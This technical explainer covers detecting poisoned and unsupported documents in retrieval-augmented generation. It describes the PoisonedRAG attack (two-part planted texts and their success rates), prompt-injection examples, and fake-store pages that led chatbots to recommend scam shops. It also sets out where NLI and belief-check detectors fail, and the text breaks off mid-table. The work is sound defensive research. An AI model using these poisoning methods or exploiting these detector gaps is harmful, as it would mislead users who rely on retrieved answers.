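# Detecting poisoned or unsupported documents in retrieval-augmented generation

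## What a retrieval system trusts, and what a detector must decide

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. On its own, a language model can draw only on its training text, which stops at a cutoff date. RAG adds newer or private material, such as today's Wikipedia, a hospital's guidelines, a company's internal files, or the open web. Chatbots that search the web before replying use RAG, as do many assistants that companies build over their own records. The collection of documents a RAG system fetches from is called its corpus.

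If a retrieved document is wrong, the answer may well be wrong too, and anyone who can add a document to the corpus has some influence over what the system tells its users. A detector tries to catch wrong or planted documents by scoring how suspect a document, or a set of documents, looks. If the score passes a threshold, the system drops the document, warns the user or refers it to a person.

### One question, from embedding to answer

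Take the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", an example from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the paper that first showed how few planted documents it takes to change a RAG system's answer. Before anyone asks anything, an encoder (a neural network trained for the purpose) has turned every text in the corpus into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding as well. The retriever then computes, for the question $Q$ and each text $T_i$ in the corpus, a similarity score

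$$S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)\big),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and for texts, and Sim is a simple measure of closeness such as the dot product. The retriever keeps the $k$ texts with the highest scores, known as the top-k. In the default set-up of Zou and colleagues' experiments $k$ is 5. The system pastes those five texts into a prompt together with the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

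None of these steps filters out false text. The encoders place a question near passages about the same subject, and a passage naming Tim Cook as head of OpenAI is as relevant to that subject as one naming Sam Altman. The top-k cut compares only similarity scores, and the prompt presents the selected passages as the material for the answer.

That leaves the model, which may have learned in training who runs OpenAI. But documents are fetched so that they can override what the model learned when the two disagree. A real change of chief executive and an invented one both reach the model as new text that contradicts its training, and a system that rejected all such text would be useless for news. So every step favors relevant text, and none checks whether it is true. This missing check is all people mean when they say that a RAG system "trusts" its documents.

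### Five ways for a document to be bad

A poisoned document is one that an adversary has planted or altered to change the system's answers. For the OpenAI question, it could be a short news item announcing that Tim Cook has left Apple for a new job. The document is poisoned because of the adversary's intent, which may not be visible in the text.

An unsupported document makes claims that no trusted evidence backs, whether or not anyone meant harm. For example, Google's AI search answers once advised people to put glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old Reddit joke, though nobody had attacked the system. A fact-checker can detect poisoned documents only because most of them are also unsupported, since they are written to spread a falsehood. But an adversary who wants a shopping assistant to favour one brand could plant a page of carefully chosen true statements, which a fact-checker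 would pass.

Outdated documents were correct when they were written. A news story of 18 November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, correctly named Mira Murati as interim chief executive, but within a week that was out of date. Whether a fact-checker approves the story depends on the date of the evidence it uses. If the evidence is current, an old article written in good faith may score as low as a planted one.

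Irrelevant documents, such as a long piece on how technology companies choose their executives, take up places in the top-k results that useful documents could have filled, though they don't directly mislead anyone.

Other documents contain instructions for the model, such as to answer "Tim Cook" whenever someone asks who runs OpenAI. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Fact-checking can't catch an instruction, which is neither true nor false. But instructions addressed to a language model look out of place in an encyclopedia or a news archive, so they are easier to detect than false statements written in the tone of a reference work. Zou and colleagues point out that earlier studies had already detected such instructions with high recall and few false alarms.

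A detector's designer must therefore decide what it is for. In a hospital, an accidental error in a dosage table is as dangerous as a malicious one, so the detector needs to check whether the claim is supported. A security team looking for an intruder needs to know whether somebody planted the text. One score can serve both purposes only to the extent that the unsupported documents are also the planted ones.

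### The 2024 starting point

Zou and colleagues imagine an attacker who picks a target question and a false answer to it, and can then only add a few texts to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the model and, in the setting that is harder for the attacker of the two, knows nothing about the retriever.

To succeed, an added text must reach the top-k and make a model that reads it give the false answer. These conditions can conflict, because a bare copy of the question would come first in almost any search but would contain no false claim for the model to repeat. The paper solves this with a two-part document. One part resembles the question so that the document is retrieved, and the other states the false claim as plain fact in about thirty words. A detector can therefore look for text that is unusually close to the question and for a claim that conflicts with other evidence.

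The experiments used three standard question sets, each with its own corpus: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5.2 million, also from Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million from the web). The researchers drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and planted five documents per question. They measured the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model and no attack, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly. When the documents were planted by an attacker who knew nothing about the retriever, the attack success rates were 97%, 99% and 91%. Results were similar for seven other models, and the paper summarizes the result as roughly 90% success with five planted documents per question in a corpus of millions. The automatic scoring counted an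 attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared in the output. When the researchers read the Natural Questions answers themselves, their figures for the same setting were within about five percentage points of the automatic ones.

The comparison runs are at least as useful for building a detector. On Natural Questions, planted text containing only the question was retrieved every time but produced the false answer in 3% of cases. Planting only the false passage, with nothing added to help retrieval, succeeded on 69% of Natural Questions and 57% of MS-MARCO questions. It succeeded on every HotpotQA question. The false passages there were similar enough to the questions to be retrieved on their own, so a detector that looks for a pasted-in question would have missed them.

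The retriever returned five texts and the attacker supplied five, and on Natural Questions about 96% of the retrieved texts were planted. The model therefore usually had no genuine document to compare with the false ones. This makes the attack look stronger than it would in a system that retrieved twenty texts. Planting several texts also makes the attack easier to detect, because a defender can look for a cluster of documents that all make the same odd claim. Attacks that need only one document leave no such cluster.

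These 2024 results are a starting point, since the models are several generations old and one-line factual questions are the easiest kind to attack and to score. Newer work on web pages and longer answers still finds the problem. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) tests defences against misleading pages that use generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing web pages so that AI answers pick them up. The pages look ordinary, and existing safeguards were largely ineffective against them. *Counter-GEO-Bench* also introduces a lightweight defence that substantially reduced the misinformation's success with little loss of usefulness, so the failure of existing safeguards does not show that defence is impossible.

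### Manipulated sources on the live web

Laboratory attacks assume that the attacker can add a text to the corpus. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that a malicious editor could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The open web has hardly any barrier, since anyone can put up a site.

In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver warned that ChatGPT was sending shoppers to fake stores. InternetUA's *ChatGPT спіймали на обмані* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, describes copies of the websites of a well-known British shoe and bag brand and of a furniture retailer. The copies offered discounts of up to 80% and collected customers' card details. According to Baba Aissa's *ChatGPT empoisonné* (2026), the fraud exploited the disappearance of an iconic brand as well as the weaknesses of language models. Once a company's own site has gone, a search for its name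 may return no authentic page, which would leave a detector that compares sources with little to check the copy against.

The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy some 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper against it. Podqi counted sellers of knock-offs as well as impostors, and its count doesn't show whether a site's owner meant to influence chatbots. The figures therefore estimate how much bad material gets through, and the number of successful attacks could be much lower.

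CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Lasso Security deliberately pushed an invented medical claim into AI answers. They used ordinary content optimization on a normal-looking website, with no hidden code or injected instructions. The success rate reached 98% "in some cases", which is the vendor's best figure, not an average. Still, the demonstration shows that plain false statements like those in the 2024 experiments also work when they have to come in through a website.

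Official guidance has begun to address these risks. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, left data quality out of scope in its general 2024 guide, *Security recommendations for a generative AI system*. On 17 November 2026 it published a guide to RAG security, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, which warns that attackers already use some of the published attacks. The new guide covers integrity as well as confidentiality and availability, and it asks operators to consider the risks in how the system accesses, selects and uses outside sources.

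### Where a detector can sit

ANSSI's three categories correspond roughly to stages of the pipeline. *Securing RAG* (2025) also groups the weak points of these systems by stage, from preparing and storing data to passing it to the model. A detector of bad documents can go in four places.

The earliest place a detector can work is the entrance to the corpus, where it examines each document once, before indexing, and adds no delay to users' queries. It may also have information that later stages lack, such as who uploaded the file. But it does not have the user's question, so it cannot flag a document for being suspiciously close to that question. A system that searches the open web has no such entrance, and the nearest equivalent is to block whole websites.

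After retrieval, the detector can compare the top-k documents with the question, with each other and with trusted evidence. It can use slow methods because it checks only five documents instead of the whole corpus, but the user has to wait while they run.

A detector can also work during generation by measuring how a document affects the model, such as how much the answer changes without the document or what happens inside the network as it processes the text. Some of these methods need access to the model's internals, which a company using a model through an API may not have.

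The last place for a detector is after the answer, where a checker compares the answer with its sources. This comparison measures faithfulness, the answer's agreement with the retrieved documents, which can be mistaken for accuracy. An answer that repeats a poisoned document word for word is faithful, so the checker needs evidence from outside the retrieved documents to catch it.

Researchers at Cornell University tested defences at several of these points against promotional text hidden in Reddit comments. They simulated the attack by inserting the text at the retrieval stage, because they considered it unethical to publish it on the live web, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. They tried excluding user-written sources, screening them with a language model before use, and checking the finished report for claims that did not hold up. Each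 defence either let the attack through or made users' answers worse, Search Engine Journal reports.

Search Engine Land notes that blocking forums stopped this route but also removed firsthand product experience and local recommendations. The text filters had trouble because an AI model had written the planted passages, which made them more fluent than what people normally post. The false recommendation was hard to detect in the finished report because the rest of the answer looked normal. These results cover one kind of attack on one kind of system, and the researchers could not run it against ChatGPT Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research, so the results do not rule out a better filter for sources, retrieved text or finished reports.

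*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies of RAG protection and found that a detector's position reveals very little about how well it protects. Across studies, defences that rerank or rewrite the retrieved documents are evaluated on five or six different families of outcome, from leaked private text to resistance to poisoning. Two papers can both report that reranking "protects" a system without measuring any of the same outcomes, so comparing detectors requires checking what each study measured.

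### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector has given eight documents a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and that somebody knows which of them are poisoned.

- Clean: 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55, 0.70
- Poisoned: 0.40, 0.80, 0.90

The threshold is the score at which the detector flags a document. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags four documents, two poisoned and two clean. Recall is the share of poisoned documents it catches, here two of three, or 67%. The miss rate is the share of poisoned documents it lets through, which is 100% minus recall, or 33%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean documents it wrongly flags, here two of five, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, here two of four, or 50%.

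A different threshold gives the same detector different figures.

| Threshold | Recall | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 100% |

An operating point is a threshold together with its miss rate and false-positive rate. The middle row is a poor operating point because 0.40 catches more poisoned documents with the same number of false alarms, and 0.75 catches as many with none. The choice between the other two rows depends on whether missing a poisoned document or discarding a clean one does more damage. Precision also depends on the mix of documents. Three of the eight documents here are poisoned, a far larger share than a real corpus is likely to contain. When poisoned documents are rare, precision can fall sharply even if recall and the false-positive rate don't change.

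ROC-AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Three poisoned and five clean documents make 15 pairs. The poisoned documents at 0.90 and 0.80 each outscore all five clean ones. The one at 0.40 outscores three but scores below the clean documents at 0.55 and 0.70. That is 13 wins in 15 pairs, a ROC-AUC of about 0.87. A tie would count as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Trust scores are high for good documents, so the scale must be reversed before counting wins the same way.

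Zou and colleagues also report "precision" and "recall", but they use these terms to measure how many planted texts reach the top-k results, so a high value favors the attacker.

Two detectors can have the same overall ranking score but make different errors at the threshold an operator chooses. Suppose a second detector scores the clean documents 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.85, and the poisoned ones 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. It also ranks the poisoned document higher in 13 of 15 pairs. It can catch all three poisoned documents with one false alarm, while the first detector needs two. But if the operator accepts no false alarms, the second detector catches only one poisoned document, and the first catches two.

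## Checking whether claims are factually supported

A fact-checking detector must determine whether one text supports another. The usual tool is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which older detectors run directly and newer ones imitate with a large language model.

### How natural language inference works

An NLI model compares a premise, which it takes as given, with a hypothesis, which it tests. The premise entails the hypothesis if anyone who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. It may instead contradict the hypothesis, or be neutral, which means it does neither. The order of the texts matters. "Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019" entails "Sam Altman leads OpenAI", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one, because it gives no date.

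The network reads the pair as a single input and computes a raw score $z$ for each verdict. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{e^{z_{\text{entail}}}+e^{z_{\text{neutral}}}+e^{z_{\text{contradict}}}}$$

Raw scores of 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Developers train these networks on large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled with one of these three categories.

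At no point does the model test the premise. A false premise entails its consequences just as firmly as a true one does.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

Detectors use this tool, or a similar one, for three comparisons. A faithfulness check takes the retrieved document as the premise and the system's answer as the hypothesis. An evidence check takes a trusted text from outside the corpus as the premise and a claim in the retrieved document as the hypothesis. A belief check compares the document's claim with the answer the language model gives without any documents.

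Suppose a user asks a RAG system who runs OpenAI on 18 November 2023, the day after Mira Murati took over from Sam Altman. The model finished training months earlier. The corpus holds a planted document naming Tim Cook, an accurate news story naming Murati and an old profile naming Altman. The trusted evidence is the board's announcement. The table gives invented entailment probabilities for each document, assuming the system answers from that document.

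| Retrieved document | Faithfulness check | Evidence check | Belief check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted item: Tim Cook | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Accurate news: Mira Murati | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Outdated profile: Sam Altman | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The faithfulness check gives all three documents the same score, because each one fully entails the answer drawn from it. The belief check rejects the planted item but also the accurate story, and approves only the outdated profile. The evidence check picks out the accurate story and gives the other two almost the same low score.

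A faithfulness check can give a planted document a low score when the attack has already failed. If the model ignores the document and answers "Mira Murati" from another source, the planted text does not entail the answer.

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, include this check as the factuality term in their Trust Index, a combined score for retrieved documents and the answer. The term takes each document as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. In a test on 100 samples, about 15 of them poisoned, a detector using only this term caught none of the poisoned samples.

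### Why faithfulness frameworks share the limit

Developers commonly measure RAG systems with frameworks built around faithfulness. In the one that Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced, a language model splits the answer into short statements and then judges whether the retrieved context supports each one. The score is

$$F=\frac{|V|}{|S|},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of statements and $|V|$ the number with support. If the context supports four statements out of five, the answer scores 0.8. Es and colleagues tested the score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. Given two answers, it preferred the one that human annotators had found more faithful in 95% of cases, against 72% when ChatGPT simply rated each answer from 0 to 10.

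*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) replaced the prompts with three small trained judges. One checks whether the passage is relevant to the question, another whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and the third whether the answer addresses the question. *ARES* trains the judges on synthetic questions and answers, and uses about 150 human-labelled examples to correct for their errors. The planted item about Tim Cook would do well with all three judges, because it is relevant, the answer matches it, and "Tim Cook" directly answers the question.

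This becomes a defect in either framework when an operator takes a high faithfulness score as a sign that the documents are sound. Both frameworks were built for tuning systems whose documents the developer already trusts, and it is not a defect for that purpose.

Even as a measure of agreement with the context, a faithfulness score depends on how it is defined. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared several ways of retrieving medical passages and found faithfulness between 0.893 and 0.902 for all of them. With no passages, faithfulness rose to 0.978. The study measured faithfulness with DeepEval, which lowers the score only for claims that contradict the context, so no claim could lower it when the context was empty. A score that counts supported statements, as Ragas does, should fall towards zero when there are no passages.

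### Splitting a text into claims

A single verdict on a paragraph that mixes true and false statements is hard to interpret, so most checkers split the text first. Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, a small model trained only for fact-checking, takes one document and one sentence at a time, so users must break up anything longer. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) had language models split a text into smaller facts, find evidence in the source for each fact and classify it before reaching an overall verdict. The models detected unsupported text better when they followed these steps.

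Each piece has to make sense on its own. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gave statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks to a language model without their documents, and discarded about 42% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. A good splitter replaces such words with the names they stand for.

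The claim scores then have to become one score again. *HalluScan* (2026) pairs each claim $c_j$ with the most similar evidence passage $e_j$ and averages:

$$s = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}P(\text{entailment}\mid e_j, c_j).$$

A high $s$ means poor support. Averaging is useful for a developer who wants to know how much of an answer is supported, but it works badly for detecting poisoned documents because true claims can mask a false one. Suppose a planted document contains four true claims about OpenAI, which trusted evidence entails with probability 0.95 each, and one false claim about its chief executive, with probability 0.01. The average entailment is 0.76, so $s$ is only 0.24 and the document appears well supported. A detector looking for planted text should instead use the lowest entailment score, here 0.01, although a single mistake by the checker can then cause it to flag a clean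 document.

A checker also has to combine scores across passages. With five retrieved passages, the entailment probabilities for one claim might be 0.94, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Their mean is 0.21, which would penalize the claim because four passages discuss something else. Checkers therefore often keep the highest value, on the assumption that one supporting passage is enough. This is sensible when the evidence is trusted, but among retrieved documents, one planted passage can give a false answer a high score no matter how many genuine passages contradict it. Detecting that conflict requires a separate test that compares the documents with each other.

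### When no passage entails the claim

Low entailment can mean that the evidence refutes a claim or that it never mentions the subject. A detector that treats the two alike will flag obscure but accurate documents. *LLMpedia* (2026) uses three verdicts to separate these cases and gives the language model that checks claims a strict rule. The model can return "refuted" only if the evidence explicitly states something incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict is "insufficient". Without this rule, a checker treats missing evidence as refutation and overcounts false claims.

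An NLI model should return a neutral verdict when a document doesn't address a claim. But Giri and colleagues found that bart-large-mnli, a widely used NLI model from Facebook, assigned a contradiction probability near 0.99 to unrelated text as well as to genuine contradictions. They therefore ignored contradiction in the factuality term and used only entailment, combined over the documents that gave a meaningful signal. If no document did, they set the term to 0.5, for "inconclusive".

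This avoids penalizing harmless off-topic passages, but it also discards the verdict that would show a document to be false. On FEVER, a set of human-written claims for checking against Wikipedia, Giri and colleagues first used bare claims of 8 to 12 words as documents, and about 70% of the factuality scores fell back to 0.5. The factuality term measured little until they lengthened the documents to 30 or 40 words.

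The answer's wording also matters, because openings such as "Based on the provided context..." lower entailment even when the answer is correct. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B wrote in this hedged, wordy way, and the combined score wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of its 85 clean samples. Giri and colleagues tested whole answers, but extracting the claims first would probably remove some of this effect, since "based on the provided context" is not a claim about the world.

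NLI models can also overlook a contradiction. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took questions that a RAG system had answered, replaced a value such as a date with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, and asked the questions again. Sometimes the model repeated the original value from memory and cited a passage that now contained the false one. Qwen2.5-7B produced 35 such claims. An NLI checker should have rejected them all, but it gave them a higher mean entailment score (0.329) than claims that did come from the passages (0.214). Its ROC-AUC for telling the two groups apart was 0.532, statistically no better than guessing, and three other entailment models also failed.

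The sample is small, but the result is serious for poison detection because a planted document may differ from the truth by only one name or number. The NLI model may not detect a wrong number even if the trusted evidence contains the right one.

### The strongest claim checkers of 2026

LLM-AggreFact is the standard benchmark for comparing claim checkers. Its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, describes it as a test of whether a supplied document logically supports a statement. The benchmark combines 11 human-labeled datasets, with claims drawn from news summaries, meeting summaries, Wikipedia sentences and answers written by language models. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing scores 50%.

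In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which return a choice from a fixed list with a probability and write no text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that such models held the top five places in mid-November. Their own system, which their company sells, matched the best of them. The table gives the average over all 11 datasets and the scores on three of them: AggreFact-CNN (long news articles and their summaries), WiCE (Wikipedia sentences and the sources they cite) and ExpertQA (answers to specialists' questions).

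| Checker | Average | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 81.9 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 87.1 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 82.7 | 60.2 |

The margin of error on GauntletScore's average is about one point either way, so the order within the table means little. Model size matters less than one might expect. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters to write a few lines of reasoning before answering yes or no, and reports a balanced accuracy of 78.1 with the reasoning and 57.5 without it.

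GauntletScore splits each claim into parts and asks two decision models a closed question about each part. Unless both find the claim supported with high confidence, a slower general-purpose model also reads it. The system starts from even odds that the claim has support and shifts the odds by a limited amount for each answer. It accepts a contradiction only when two models agree on it. On AggreFact-CNN it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its component models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. Several of the extra catches came from reading a summary sentence by sentence. On WiCE the same strictness made the system reject fair paraphrases, and it accepted only 71% of supported claims, against 88% for the component model alone.

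Averaged over the datasets, GauntletScore keeps 81.9% of supported claims (a false-positive rate of about 18%) and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones (a miss rate of about 23%). If a document makes five supported claims and the errors are independent, all five pass 37% of the time ($0.819^5$). Real errors are probably not independent, and the threshold can be adjusted, but at this setting a detector that drops a document over a single rejected claim would discard many clean documents.

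Two checkers with similar overall scores can also make different errors. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) gave the same 495 claims to Jev and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Balanced accuracy was 73.3 for Jev and 73.8 for Astra, a difference well within the noise. But Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims as supported, while Astra accepted 14%. Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about five cents. Checking ten claims in each of five documents would therefore cost about 45 cents per question with Astra and a quarter of a cent with Jev, so an operator might choose Jev even though it misses more unsupported claims.

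The labels behind these scores are unreliable. Seo and colleagues re-examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and judged 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected or removed those examples, a MiniCheck model fell from second place to fifth among nine checkers. AggreFact-CNN fared worst, as its count of unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21. GauntletScore's widest lead is on this dataset, so that lead deserves some suspicion. *InFi-Check* (2026) takes another approach to reliable labels, inserting one known type of error at a time into a well-supported text.

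Some weaknesses recur across checkers. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, re-evaluated five of them on 11 datasets and found a bias against heavily paraphrased text and text that draws on distant parts of the source. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck did much worse than larger models on claims that required combining several facts. Both weaknesses would produce false alarms on accurate documents worded differently from the evidence.

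### Checking a document against outside evidence

LLM-AggreFact supplies the document and treats it as correct. Under the convention that Do Rosario and Atef describe, a claim that is true but does not follow from the document counts as unsupported. To use the same checkers to detect poisoned documents, an operator has to take the claims from the retrieved document and use a trusted source as the premise. The detector extracts the claims, searches the trusted source for passages about each one, and runs the checker on each claim-passage pair.

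The search adds its own errors, which the leaderboard does not measure. Hobbs and Hinson switched off GauntletScore's web search for the benchmark, so its score of 79.5 does not measure how well the system finds evidence. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a fuller system, which retrieves the five best evidence sentences for each scientific claim and has a language model answer "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence". The prompt instructs the model to pay attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately", where a small change can reverse a finding.

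Good evidence seems to matter more than a better checker. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes tests of leading models on a fact-checking task with several grades of truth. The models did poorly even with added reasoning and web search, but high-quality, curated evidence helped. A web search may also return pages from the adversary who planted the document.

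The operator must also decide which sources count as evidence and as of what date claims are judged. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) specified both for 1,913 claims taken from language models' answers to questions about misleading Japanese social-media posts. All six models they tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. An overall accuracy score does not show this difference, which matters here because a planted document's false claim is normally the one that answers the question.

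A checker may not use the evidence even when it has the right evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models for a verdict and the sentences supporting it, then deleted those sentences and asked again. A checker that relied on them should have switched to "not enough information". On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini kept about 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion, and Llama 3.1 8B kept about 56%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the Llama model's accuracy from 83% to 96% but made this problem much worse, as the model then kept 89% of that accuracy without the evidence. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be legitimate, since the remaining text can contain another supporting sentence, but Deng and colleagues found signs inside the models of a shift towards remembered knowledge.

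Their remedy is to train the model on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without, where the correct output without evidence is "not enough information". After this training, the model was still 96% accurate with the evidence, but it kept less than 1% of that accuracy when the evidence was removed. The models tested were small and older, but the experiment is easy to repeat on any checker before relying on it. A checker that answers from memory will approve an outdated document even if the trusted source contradicts it.

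If a trusted source covers the question, the system could answer from that source instead of checking the retrieved document against it. The check is useful when the trusted source covers some of the document's claims but lacks the detail the user wants. For a company's internal files, there may be no outside evidence to check against.

### Checking a document against the model's memory

A belief check compares a document's claims with what the model learned in training. It needs no trusted source, and an adversary who can edit the corpus cannot change what the model learned. TRIS, a filter by Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), includes such a check. A language model first answers the question without documents. It then summarizes what each retrieved document claims and judges whether the claim is compatible with its own answer. The filter drops a document only if it strongly contradicts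 that answer and shows no sign of a legitimate update. It keeps any document that the model cannot judge with confidence.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) estimates whether a claim is true from signals such as the model's internal activations or output probabilities as it processes the claim, rather than from a written answer. This avoids a search, which can take from a fraction of a second to several seconds per claim.

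Either way, the check depends on the model's knowledge of the subject. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, asked Llama 3.1 to verify claims from memory, and it returned "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half. In the Stanford tests, models relying on memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance over all the verdicts. Models also differ widely. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that in Google's tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on questions answered from memory and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31%. Newer models have replaced both, but no public model can recall private data such as a hospital's internal dosage table.

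True updates are harder to handle because they contradict the model's training data, just as invented news does. TRIS makes an exception for legitimate updates, but the planted item about Tim Cook is also written as an update and reports that he left Apple. The checking model has to judge which change is plausible, and Altman's sudden dismissal, though real, was not especially plausible. Making the rule stricter to exclude more planted news also discards more real news.

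Bin Munir and colleagues report that their check also removes some clean passages whose wording differs from what the model predicts. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, clean accuracy with the filter was 16 points below that of the system with no attack. They attribute the gap to the belief check removing evidence needed to answer the questions.

A model relying on its memory is less likely to catch a small falsehood than a large one. When Abbas and colleagues moved a date by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original date in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. They measured the model's ordinary answers without asking it to check anything, so a dedicated check should do better, but slightly wrong dates would probably still be harder to catch. In about a quarter of cases, the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave both the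 false value and the one it remembered, and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

Such an objection is a better reason to look for outside evidence than to delete the document. A checker could distinguish the planted item from the news about Murati by consulting the board's announcement, but not from memory.

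## Checking documents against themselves and each other

A detector that has no trusted evidence can still look for contradictions. If two statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false, and an NLI model can often detect the contradiction without outside evidence. But the contradiction does not show which statement is false, so the detector also needs a rule for choosing between them, and most such rules favour the majority.

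### Comparing the two halves of a document

Giri and colleagues check each retrieved document against itself by splitting it in the middle and running an NLI model on the two halves. They treat a strong contradiction as a sign of poisoning. This works best when an attacker leaves the original text in place and adds something at the end. For example, if a page recommends a slow hashing function for storing passwords and an attacker appends a sentence saying that plain text is just as safe, the second half contradicts the first. An appended instruction to ignore the page's advice conflicts with it in much the same way.

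An attacker who changes a number in place leaves no such conflict. If a page gives OpenAI's founding year as 2005 instead of 2015, nothing else on the page contradicts it unless the date appears twice.

Giri and colleagues tested four kinds of edit on documents from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with 15 poisoned samples for each kind. Their full detector, which includes the comparison of halves, caught all 15 documents with appended instructions, 8 with appended contradictions, 3 with misleading qualifiers and none with swapped names or numbers. A separate list of suspicious phrases helped it catch the instructions, so that result doesn't measure the comparison of halves alone.

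Eight out of 15 is a poor result for appended contradictions, which this check should handle well. One likely reason is where the check splits each document. The documents were a question followed by its answer, 20 to 30 words in all, so the first half may contain little more than the question, which contains no claim to contradict. In a second test, on 40 secure-coding rules, the detector missed all 12 appended contradictions. Comparing individual claims would avoid the arbitrary split but require many more comparisons. Legitimate pages can also fail the check, such as an article that states a popular myth and then refutes it.

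### Comparing every pair of documents

A changed number may stand out when there are other documents to compare it with. In the secure-coding test, the detector caught 7 of 12 rules with a swapped identifier or value. Giri and colleagues attribute these detections to inconsistencies between the rules. The detector also raised 17 false alarms on 68 clean samples.

Comparing every pair among $k$ documents takes $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons: 10 for five documents, 45 for ten and 1,225 for fifty. Running the NLI model in both directions doubles the number. Giri and colleagues' full evaluation took about 15 seconds per question for five documents, most of it for up to 20 NLI runs on a CPU. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) took about 0.03 seconds to check the pairs among ten documents, because it used a GPU and compared short answers instead of whole documents.

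The detector then has to turn its verdicts on pairs of documents into a score for each document. If it flags every document that any other document contradicts, one planted document among five is enough to get the four honest ones flagged. It is better to score each document by the share of the other documents that contradict it. The table assumes that honest documents agree with each other, that planted documents agree with each other, and that the NLI model makes no mistakes.

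| Planted documents out of five | Conflict share of each honest document | Conflict share of each planted document |
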